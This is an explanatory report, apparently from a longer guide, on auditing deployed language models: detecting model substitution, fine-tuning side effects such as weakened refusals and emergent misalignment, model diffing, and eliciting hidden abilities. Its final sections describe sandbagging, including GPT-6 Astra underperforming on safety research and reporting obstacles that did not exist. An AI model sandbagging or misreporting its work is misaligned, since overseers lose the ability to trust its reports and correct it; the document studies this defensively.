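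Gao and colleagues used such a test on companies that host Llama, a family of models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services gave replies that were statistically incompatible with the developer's own weights, according to Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026). Some of these hosts may have compressed the model to save money, and others may have used different settings, so the result doesn't prove that they cheated.

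The rank-based uniformity test in Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needs only one reply from the service to each prompt. The tester generates many replies to that prompt with a trusted copy and scores every reply by how unexpected its words are to the trusted model. The service's reply then gets a rank:

r = (number of trusted replies with a lower score) / (number of trusted replies)

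To check whether a model has been replaced, a tester can score its reply to a prompt against replies from a trusted copy. The reply's rank, r, is the fraction of trusted replies that score lower, with ties broken at random. If 97 of 100 score lower, r is 0.97. One high rank is weak evidence of a change, because the trusted model would sometimes produce it too. Over many prompts, though, ranks from the same model should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the model or its settings have changed. The tester has to run the trusted model locally to compute the scores, so this works for downloadable models but not for those that a developer only rents out.

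Chauvin and colleagues' method is much cheaper. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and some services return the highest of these probabilities on request. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the logarithms of the probabilities. After several repetitions on two dates, the tester computes:

S = average of |ā₁ − ā₂| over all the tokens seen

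ā₁ and ā₂ are each token's average log probabilities on the two dates. The probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the tester again uses random splits to judge whether S is unusually large.

The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models, with detection measured on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tracking probabilities scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for rerunning 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for a two-sample test on text. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, although all three methods struggled with a lighter form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added numbers. The gap between 0.915 and 0.878 could be due to chance, but hourly checks cost 14 cents a year with probability tracking and $332 with the algebra questions.

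The method's main drawback is that few services return the probabilities it needs. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach did so. The researchers monitored 189 services from ten hosts every hour for more than four months. For the six hosts with the highest rates of change, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per service per year.

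Bruckner's method works when a service returns only text. The tester repeatedly asks for a one-word answer, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each overuses different answers, so the pattern of answers helps to identify the model. Bruckner collected such patterns from 165 models for $34.44. With the full set of questions, the method could be set to wrongly reject 7.3 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3 per cent of impostors. With about 120 short requests, both rates were 10.6 per cent. A retailer that ran the full check every week would get about four false alarms a year. The study left out models whose hidden reasoning users can't switch off, including some leading products.

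All these methods work less well when a host replaces the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, examines a host that sends 10 per cent of requests to a cheaper model. After adjusting for honest differences between hosts, such as how much randomness they permit, *API-TAIL* finds that adapted versions of the two-sample and rank-based tests never detected the substitution in 200 requests.

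The company's own method adjusts for the settings and then counts the individual replies that the claimed model would still be unlikely to produce. It detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was an older release of the same model.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost | Detection |
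|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on text | Replies now, and replies from a trusted copy or an earlier date | $146 a year for hourly checks | 0.670 on small changes |
| Rank-based test | One reply per prompt and a local copy of the model | Many local replies per prompt | None at 10 per cent substitution in 200 requests |
| Token probabilities | A service that returns probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | 0.915 on small changes |
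| One-word answers | Text replies and a trusted reference | About $0.21 per model | 7.3 per cent errors of each kind |
| API-TAIL | One reply per prompt and a local copy | Under $0.16 per check, plus 2 to 8 minutes of local computing | At least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 settings |

The figures in the last column come from different experiments, so they don't form a ranking. A retailer that rents a closed model should track probabilities if its host returns them, or one-word answers if not, and compare them with its own earlier results. If the retailer suspects its host of substituting only some answers, detection is harder, and the best methods require a local copy of the model.

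### A change without an explanation

When the hourly check raises an alarm, the host may have installed a new model, compressed the old one, edited its hidden instructions or moved it to different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately treat all of these as changes, because any of them could affect a customer's product. Their statistic is therefore large whenever the probabilities change, whatever the cause.

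The size of the statistic also doesn't measure how much the model's abilities have changed. One step of fine-tuning can set off the alarm without making the assistant any better at handling invoices. But a new tool in the retailer's own harness could give the assistant important abilities without setting off the alarm, because the check sends only the letter "x" to the model and doesn't use the tool.

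The alarm is best used to decide when to run more demanding tests. The engineer can run it every hour and repeat the regression tests and failed tasks only when it goes off. With one or two changes a year, he could investigate each one. If he can run both the old and new models, he can also use model diffing, a set of methods for describing how they differ.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose that a host run the model inside secure hardware that signs each output together with a record of the exact model and settings. Any change to either would alter the record, so deployers would not have to guess whether one had occurred. The host would have to cooperate, and AI companies do not yet have the necessary hardware and key management at commercial scale. Even then, the record would show that something had changed but not what the new model can do.

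### Switches in the middle of a task

Most identity tests assume that one model handles a whole conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studies resellers that start a conversation with the model the customer has paid for and finish it with a cheaper one. The incentive to switch is strong because each turn resends the whole conversation, so later turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52 to 61 per cent.

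When a cheaper model takes over a conversation, it tends to imitate the style of the earlier replies, which makes it harder to recognise. A program trained to identify models by their writing recognised DeepSeek's model 97 per cent of the time when that model had written the whole conversation, but 72 per cent of the time when it took over from Claude Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a smaller model from the same developer as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87 to 54 per cent.

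Tests that ask for random numbers still caught the substitutes, but they also flagged honest hosts. A long conversation changes the numbers a model tends to pick, so its answers no longer match a reference taken from fresh conversations. At the chosen threshold, the test flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28 per cent of long conversations and the genuine Gemma, a Google model, in all of them.

Tian sends the same conversation history to the official model several times and checks whether the suspect reply stands out from the official model's answers. On two closed models, this detected 81 per cent of substitutions after four checked turns and raised false alarms in 5.6 per cent of conversations without a substitution. The checks cost about 45 cents per conversation for Sonnet. They require access to the official model and would not help if the official service itself had changed.

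Switching models can also affect how well the work gets done. Tian cites several studies from 2026. Khraishi and colleagues found that switching models for only the last turn changed performance, and that the separate effects of the earlier and later models explained about 70 per cent of the variation. Ganz and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often when they continued work another model had begun. Choi and colleagues found that behaviour can carry over from one model to the next when agents change models between sessions.

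The retailer therefore can't use separate tests of the two models to predict what will happen when a conversation switches between them. Suppose a classifier blocks a customer's request just after the assistant has issued a refund, and the fallback model takes over. The fallback model has to work out from the record that the payment has already gone through. The engineer can test this in a copy of the payment software by starting refunds with one model, finishing them with the other, and counting how many times each customer gets paid.

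## What fine-tuning adds or uncovers, and how to find it

The retailer's software firm fine-tuned its model on old customer-service conversations so that the assistant would handle complaints better. That training adjusted numbers that also shape the model's replies on every other subject, so it may also change how well the assistant adds up invoices or how it responds when somebody asks for help with a crime.

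### What happens during fine-tuning

The firm first collects examples, each with a customer's message and a good reply, and sets some aside for testing. A training program then runs the model on a message and the beginning of its reply, and checks how probable the model makes the token that comes next in the example. It adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that token more probable. Over a whole reply, the program tries to reduce this quantity:

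loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the customer's message, yₜ is token number t of the example reply, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token, given everything before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11.

The firm also chooses a learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, and how many times to go through the examples. To save money, it may use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, often less than 1 per cent of the total. Finally, the firm tests several versions on the examples it set aside and ships the one with the best score.

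That score covers only complaints. On other tasks, the model may have lost an ability, gained a new one, or become reliable at something it could already do but rarely did. Its propensities can also change while its abilities stay the same.

### Uncovering an ability or creating one

Testers can elicit a hidden ability with better prompts and tools, or by training the model, which changes its weights. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one. Training elicits an ability if it makes the model more likely to produce something it could already produce within a realistic budget, and creates one if it expands what the model can produce within that budget. The budget matters because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so in theory it could already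 write almost anything.

A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether training added an ability or uncovered one. Suppose a firm tests two models on 20 programming tasks, with one attempt at each. Both solve none before training and 18 afterwards. Before training, the first model had a 2 per cent chance of solving each task, so it had a 67 per cent chance of scoring zero. In 100 attempts at a single task, it would have had an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. The second model would have failed all 100 attempts. Training therefore elicited an ability the first model already had, but created it in the second.

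Training can also make a rare behaviour common very suddenly. Some methods reward good replies while holding the model close to its original version. For two possible replies, a and b, Li and Liu's analysis gives:

odds after training = odds before training × e^((Rₐ − R_b) / β)

The odds are the probability of a divided by the probability of b, Rₐ and R_b are the rewards for the two replies, and β sets how closely the method keeps the model to the original. If the original model gives reply a in 1 per cent of cases and reply b in the rest, and the exponent is 7, the share of reply a rises to about 92 per cent. If the original model never gives reply a, this method cannot raise its share, whatever the reward.

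Some abilities require a long chain of unlikely steps, so a model might not succeed even in thousands of attempts. Teaching a model these abilities usually requires something extra, such as a search through partial solutions, a tool, or examples from a stronger model. The name of the training method is therefore weak evidence of whether an ability is new. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers may create an ability, while training with rewards may only strengthen an existing one.

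Li and Liu ran no experiments, and their boundary between elicited and created abilities depends on how many attempts are allowed, since an ability that doesn't appear in 100 attempts may appear in 10,000. The distinction is still useful to a deployer because no test of the original model could have revealed an ability that fine-tuning created. Anyone renting the original model could have found an elicited ability by trying often enough, and the developer's tests might have covered it. Earlier research cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has.

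### Gains and losses elsewhere

Narrow training can leave a model's other abilities almost unchanged. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on a task about where lines of text break. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 4.6. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 65.4 to 64.9 per cent, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, stayed at 52.5 per cent. A second training method for the same task, also designed to shape the model's internal activity, lowered its score on each test by about 3 points.

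Fine-tuning settings can matter as much as the data. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools and fill in their inputs, then measured older abilities such as programming, mathematics and following instructions. A version trained with a lower learning rate and fewer examples per adjustment scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the old ones. The new task's test has only 97 questions, so a firm that picked the version with the best score on it would have gained about one correct answer and lost a good deal of general ability.

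Joshi and colleagues suggest adding each version's gain on the new task to its change on the old ones and choosing the version with the highest total. A small sample of the old tests is enough for this. A shop might weight the two parts differently, since its assistant needs arithmetic more than chemistry.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports little sign that fine-tuning a model for one programming task improves related skills. In all six settings tested, the fine-tuned models improved at the task they were trained on, but not consistently at the others. Published models that other teams had tuned for one popular benchmark got worse in 18 of 28 comparisons on other tests and better in 10, a split that could easily be due to chance.

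Testing a model on new examples of the same kind can also overstate its improvement. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) trained fourteen models on people's choices in psychology experiments. All fourteen predicted the choices of new participants in the same experiments better than the best untrained model did. On eighteen experiments that were not in the training data, only three still beat the best untrained model. The software firm could see a similar drop if it tests its model on complaints about sofas and then sells it to a shop that gets complaints about kitchen installations.

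### Harmless training and weaker refusals

A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, so training that weakens refusals can expose abilities the deployer has never seen. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless.

The most detailed study since then is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion weights. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7 per cent of them, up from 24.3 per cent before fine-tuning.

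Training on varied instructions and answers weakened refusals the most. Alpaca, a widely used dataset of this kind, weakened them in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Llama-3.1-8B gave a plan for robbing a bank after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics. Mathematics weakened refusals in only one of the seven models, and medical exam questions in none.

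Even so, a firm can't assume that mathematics is safe to train on. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B, became substantially less safe after training on the same mathematics problems. Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement, and chance also plays a part. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed, the compliance rate typically changed by about 5 points and once by 26. So if the software firm retrains its model on the same conversations, it needs to test refusals again.

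For each original model, Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to sort harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, the gap between the two kinds had shrunk to a median of 38 per cent of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87 per cent in the others. The fine-tuned models therefore still had the information that a request was harmful. A probe can't show whether a model uses that information, but the result fits a change in propensity better than a lost ability.

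Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in one language but not another, so a firm that checks only one language can miss the change. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then sent it harmful requests and had an automatic safety classifier check the answers. The share of answers flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 per cent in Korean, with no detectable change in English. The Korean rate rose just as much when the training data contained no Korean.

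### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's propensities much more broadly. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only when the harmful behaviour appears outside the subject of the training and doesn't come from a loss of ability.

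Researchers tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had changed, so a single score can hide the problem that matters to a particular deployer.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the intended task. Where it appeared, stopping training earlier avoided it and kept an average of 93 per cent of the progress on the task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as brittle. A few good examples seemed to undo it almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from differences in the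 length of the training replies.

### When a safety test misreads the model

Some reported losses of safety may be measurement errors. For *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four small models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five harmless datasets. One dataset consists of multiple-choice science questions, each answered with a single letter. After training on it, some models also answered dangerous requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, an automatic safety judge, classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, although they showed a lost ability to write normal answers rather than a willingness to do harm.

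The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than before on one set of dangerous requests and less safe on another. The result also depends on whether the judge checks for refusals or for harmful content, because a model can answer a dangerous question with harmless general advice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that firms measuring whether replies are safe also measure whether they are coherent.

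This objection is strongest for models that learn to give very short answers. It is weaker against the results of Cao and colleagues, whose judges put incoherent replies in a separate category. Two judges from different model families agreed on whether a reply complied in 98.7 per cent of cases. Nikkumbh and colleagues had three Korean readers from outside the team check their classifier without knowing which answers came from the fine-tuned model. Each reader found an increase in unsafe answers, but only about 40 to 75 per cent as large as the classifier had reported. The share of the model's Korean answers to harmless questions that the classifier flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points after training, so the classifier was probably reacting partly to a change in style. Fine-tuning therefore does weaken refusals, but a figure from one automatic judge may overstate the effect.

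The studies also give no simple rule about how long to train. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment from insecure code appeared late, which favours stopping early. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmful replies generally became more common during the first passes through the data and less common later. The two effects have different causes, so the software firm has to test several versions of its own model.

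### Comparing two models' replies

Every test so far looks for a change that somebody has already thought of. Model diffing works in the other direction: it compares two models and asks what is different. The simplest kind needs only their replies. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a version with these steps:

1. Send the same 1,000 varied prompts to both models.
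2. Have a language model describe how the two replies to each prompt differ.
3. Group similar descriptions and turn each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers".
4. Send both models 500 fresh prompts, and have a judge model decide for each pair of replies whether the hypothesis applies and, if so, whether it names the right model.

The fresh prompts guard against patterns that appeared in the first set by luck. They give two figures for each hypothesis:

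frequency = (pairs where the hypothesis applies) / (all pairs)

accuracy = (pairs where it names the right model) / (pairs where it applies)

In one trial with a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the method produced the hypothesis that the trained model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The hypothesis had an accuracy of 100 per cent but applied to only 3.4 per cent of the prompts (17 of 500), so a firm that looked only for common differences would have missed it. The method also detected that the trained model's replies were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

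Kempf and colleagues then compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public. The newer one used tables in 13.9 per cent of its replies, up from 0.7 per cent, a change Google had not documented. A retailer whose website can't display tables would want to know this before switching.

The method failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume every user was a woman. Few of the prompts brought out this assumption, so the comparison found only side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies. The same would happen with any ability that the prompts don't call for, including one that somebody has trained the model to hide. A behaviour that appears in one reply out of 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing at all in 1,000 prompts.

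### Reading probabilities and internal activity

Other methods look for traces of training that don't show up in the replies. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that two models give to each possible next token. Both models read the same ordinary web text, and at every position the researchers compute:

Δ(v) = score of token v in the fine-tuned model − score of token v in the original

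One method lists the tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning at each position in a text, then counts which ones appear most often across the whole text. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score than before even in the middle of a news article, although it would never write the word there. On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method requires the scores for all tokens, and the original and fine-tuned models must divide text into tokens in the same way.

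Comparing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, before and after fine-tuning can reveal what it was trained for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces* describes tests on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, and translated the result into words. They also added an amplified version of the difference back into the fine-tuned model, which then wrote text resembling its training data. An AI agent given these clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

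Those models were unusually easy cases because each was trained on examples that were all alike. The trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining held up better, even with two parts general text to one part specialized examples. Training a model only on furniture complaints might leave a clear trace, but mixing in general conversations to protect the model's other abilities would make the trace harder to find.

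Researchers can go further and use a crosscoder to try to list the differences between two models' internal activity. This separate network learns a common dictionary of features, recurring patterns of activity that researchers can often describe in words. A feature that only one model uses is a possible difference between them. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model and compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, two models from different companies. Strengthening a feature they found in Qwen made its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions more closely, and weakening it had the opposite effect. They also found a feature in Llama for claims of American superiority.

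In an artificial test with known answers, this design found more of the real differences than an ordinary crosscoder but also raised more false alarms. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a feature can seem unique to one model partly because of how the dictionary was trained. It can also be hard to tell whether a feature comes from fine-tuning itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one remedy, training the dictionary in stages to separate the effect of the new data from that of the new model.

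Ordinary crosscoders also work poorly on narrow fine-tuning, because so little of the model changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduced a crosscoder that focuses on the differences between the models, and it found the features behind the trained behaviour in ten test models. It did about as well as methods that do not build a dictionary, so building one may not always be worth the extra work.

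One crosscoder method is designed to predict the side effects of fine-tuning without access to the training data. *Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method is up to 95 per cent accurate at predicting which subjects a model will get worse at after researchers remove dangerous knowledge from it. For emergent misalignment, the paper reports 50 per cent accuracy in its introduction but 68.2 per cent in its results, so the method's accuracy on that task is unclear.

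| Method | Access it needs | What it found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing replies | Text replies from both models | Harmful advice in a Qwen model; new formatting in Gemini | Misses whatever the prompts don't bring out |
| Diff Mining | Scores for all tokens from both models | Words related to about a third of planted biases | Produces word lists that somebody has to interpret |
| Activation differences | Internal activity of both models | The purpose of the training in narrowly trained models | Fades when the training data are mixed |
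| Crosscoders | Internal activity of both models on a very large amount of text | Political leanings in Qwen and Llama | False alarms and heavy computation |

### Fine-tuning without holding the weights

Many companies fine-tune through a developer's interface. The company uploads examples, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the company receives only a model name to use in its requests. It can't use activation differences or crosscoders. It mostly can't use Diff Mining either, even if the service returns the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, because a token's score can rise steeply while the token remains too unlikely to be included. The developer has the weights of both the original and fine-tuned models and could run all these methods, so a large customer could ask for the results.

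The company can still compare the two models' replies, as long as the original model remains on sale. It should give both models the same instructions and tools, and test them on its own customers' messages and on more varied prompts. Comparing the original model with itself would show how many "differences" appear when nothing has changed. If the fine-tuned model passes a task that the original failed, giving the original 100 more attempts may show whether it already had the ability.

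The company may also have some control over the training. Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop GPT-4o's training early because they could not obtain intermediate versions of the model, so they cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of its usual value. This removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the performance on the task. Nikkumbh and colleagues added copies of a few dozen of the original model's refusals to the training data. This reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers, but the model refused harmless requests more often.

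The furniture retailer is less directly involved, because its software firm did the training. It can ask which model the firm started from and rent that model for a comparison. If the firm won't say, the retailer can still save the assistant's replies to a fixed set of prompts and compare them with the replies after each update. That would show what the latest round of training changed, but not what the first round did.

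## Testing for abilities that nobody has listed

Comparing saved replies, like any other test, reveals only what somebody thought to ask about. If the retailer's engineer writes fifty tasks about orders, refunds and invoices, he may learn a good deal about them, but he won't learn that the assistant can also write a passable lawyer's letter demanding 2,000 euros from the shop. Fifty more tasks might not help, because he would base them on the same idea of what the assistant is for. He needs ideas from other sources, such as his colleagues, another AI model, or the list of things the assistant can access.

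### People with time and no list

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) write in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* that people usually get to know a new model through trial and error alongside benchmarks. People found by trial and error that models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", a question that would have looked too easy for a benchmark.

The retailer should pick explorers who know different things. A refund clerk knows the excuses customers use, the engineer knows the tools, and a colleague who uses chatbots at home may know tricks the other two haven't seen. The explorers should test the whole assistant, connected to a copy of the payment software.

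Each explorer should write down a prediction before every attempt, so that a surprising result can be defined as one that contradicts the prediction. Surprise is hard to judge otherwise. When Lu and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark the surprising tasks in their experiment, the workers marked about 37 per cent, too many to be useful. A model was also unreliable at judging what people would find surprising, so the researchers chose their examples by hand.

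Under the protocol from Britain's AI Security Institute, testers set a baseline, decide in advance how they will analyse the results, run a small pilot and look for gross faults, such as a tool that the model never manages to use. They also record what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it. The institute asks testers to consider what kind of misuser they are standing in for, since misusers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and computing power. For the retailer, that might be a bored teenager or an organised refund fraudster. The institute also thinks such experiments could serve as forecasts, because what takes skilled effort with today's model may be easy with a later one.

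### Tasks from tools and permissions

Deployers can choose test tasks more systematically by starting from the assistant's tools and permissions, which don't depend on what anyone believes about the model. The retailer's engineer lists everything the assistant can read, change or send, and asks what a very able employee with the same access could do, whether helpful or harmful. Security engineers look for threats to ordinary software in a similar way.

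The assistant now has three tools: it can look up orders, issue refunds and run short programs. That gives 9 ordered pairs, counting a tool used twice, and 27 sequences of three. Some of the resulting tasks would be:

| Tools | Task to try on the copy |
|---|---|
| Lookup, lookup | Find out what a neighbour bought, given only a street name |
| Refund, refund | Obtain 900 euros as five refunds of 180 |
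| Lookup, program | List every late delivery this year and add up the compensation due |
| Lookup, program, refund | Pay that compensation without a person approving each payment |

With ten tools, the list has 10,000 sequences of four, so the engineer has to choose which to test, starting with those that use tools that move money or expose personal data. This approach also misses abilities that need no tool, such as writing the lawyer's letter.

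### A second model that writes the tasks

Lu and colleagues automated the search. One model, which they call the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject. The two can be copies of the same model. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The researchers start an archive with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
2. The scientist sees a sample of the archive and proposes a new family of two related tasks, with instructions and a scoring program.
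3. The scientist tries the family on the subject, reads the results, and corrects errors or changes the difficulty, in up to five rounds of revision.
4. A model compares the family with its five nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject makes five attempts, reasoning step by step. Ordinary code marks answers that are simply right or wrong, and a judge model marks the rest.
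6. The family goes into the archive as a success if the subject passes at least 60 per cent of the time. The loop then returns to step 2.
7. At the end, the scientist sorts the tasks into groups and writes a report on the subject's strengths and failures.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds cost $450 and produced 1,330 new task families, at about 34 cents per family. The families fell into 25 groups, from legal drafting to musical notation. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed to apply three simple changes to a sentence in sequence. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

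The choice of scientist affects what the search finds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new families at about one and a half times the cost, many on unusual subjects such as languages for species that navigate by echo. A retailer could use two scientists from different developers, since each may produce tasks that the other would not.

The researchers also had people check the tasks from the GPT-4o run. The participants considered 92.2 per cent of them clear and valid. To compare the automatic marks with the participants' marks, the researchers used the F1 score:

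F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of automatic passes that people also passed, and R is the share of people's passes that the automatic marking also passed. The score was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic marking was slightly too generous, and agreement fell on tasks that people rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, people passed far fewer answers, but the automatic pass rate barely changed. This is a serious weakness for finding unexpected abilities, because many of the most important ones would show up on difficult tasks.

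The experiments also used only single text requests, without tools, so the same set-up could not have revealed that an assistant can split a refund. To find that, the retailer would have to give the scientist a description of the assistant's tools and run its tasks on the copy of the payment software.

Later systems change parts of the loop. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had a model divide mathematics into 78 abilities and write 8,529 tasks. To avoid testing everything, their system predicts the score on each untested ability from the scores on similar ones. In one version, it then tests the ability whose prediction is least certain:

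next ability = the x with the largest Var[f(x)]

Here f(x) is the predicted score on ability x, and Var is the variance, a measure of uncertainty. This approach saves money if similar abilities have similar scores. But a model that reads invoices well may misread delivery notes, and the system might delay testing them because the predicted score looks reliable. The system also chooses only from abilities that the first model listed.

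*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loop to evolve new models as well as tasks. The scientist has to attempt its own task first, which exposes faults in the scoring program. The system then removes tasks that no model in the population can solve. This discards broken tasks, but also good ones that are slightly too hard for the current models. A retailer should have a person review the removed tasks and add the sound ones to its file of failed tasks.

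### Testing the elicitation methods

Researchers test elicitation methods by hiding an ability on purpose, so that they can blame any failure on the method. They train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password and to perform badly otherwise. Testers who don't know the password then try to recover the ability, and the researchers can compare the result with the unlocked model:

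share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 10 per cent when locked and 70 per cent with the password, testers who reach 55 per cent have recovered three quarters of the hidden performance.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring out abilities that models had been trained to hide, even when the demonstrations all came from one narrow subject. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, often worked without demonstrations, but it was less reliable and requires someone who can recognise a good answer.

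*The Elicitation Game* (2025) made the ability harder to recover. It tested ordinary password-locked models and models trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind an ability. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the circuit-broken models. Combining methods seemed to help.

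If the retailer's assistant fails to write a program even after some carefully written prompts, the retailer could ask its software firm to fine-tune a spare copy on a few good examples and test that copy. Training on many examples might create the ability rather than reveal it.

Real cases may be harder than these exercises. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. Further training again brought out hidden abilities, but the researchers warn that a password lock may be easier to break than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning. The testers tried several other promising detection methods only after they knew the answers. With ten models and one team of testers, the study can't give reliable detection rates.

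### Doing worse on purpose

Deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. A model might sandbag to seem safer than it is, or because it objects to the task but doesn't refuse openly.

OpenAI's report, quoted at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes something like the second case in GPT-6 Astra. Researchers noticed that on safety work, Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. They then gave it matched programming tasks with two descriptions. Astra met about 16 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when the work was described as improving AI capabilities, and about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed almost no gap.

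Telling Astra to be careful made its gap 50 per cent larger. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model considers such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitoring software did not flag the behaviour.

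In September, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quoted OpenAI's statement in Astra's system card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI adds that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which it was instructed to do so, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

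The retailer can make the same comparison of two descriptions with little effort. Suppose the engineer asks the assistant for ways to cheat the refund system and gets three feeble ideas. Before concluding that it can't produce any others, he should ask it to find the gaps in the shop's refund policy ahead of an audit. If the second list is much better, the first was weak because of how the model interpreted the request, and a customer could find the better wording too.

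### Recognising a test

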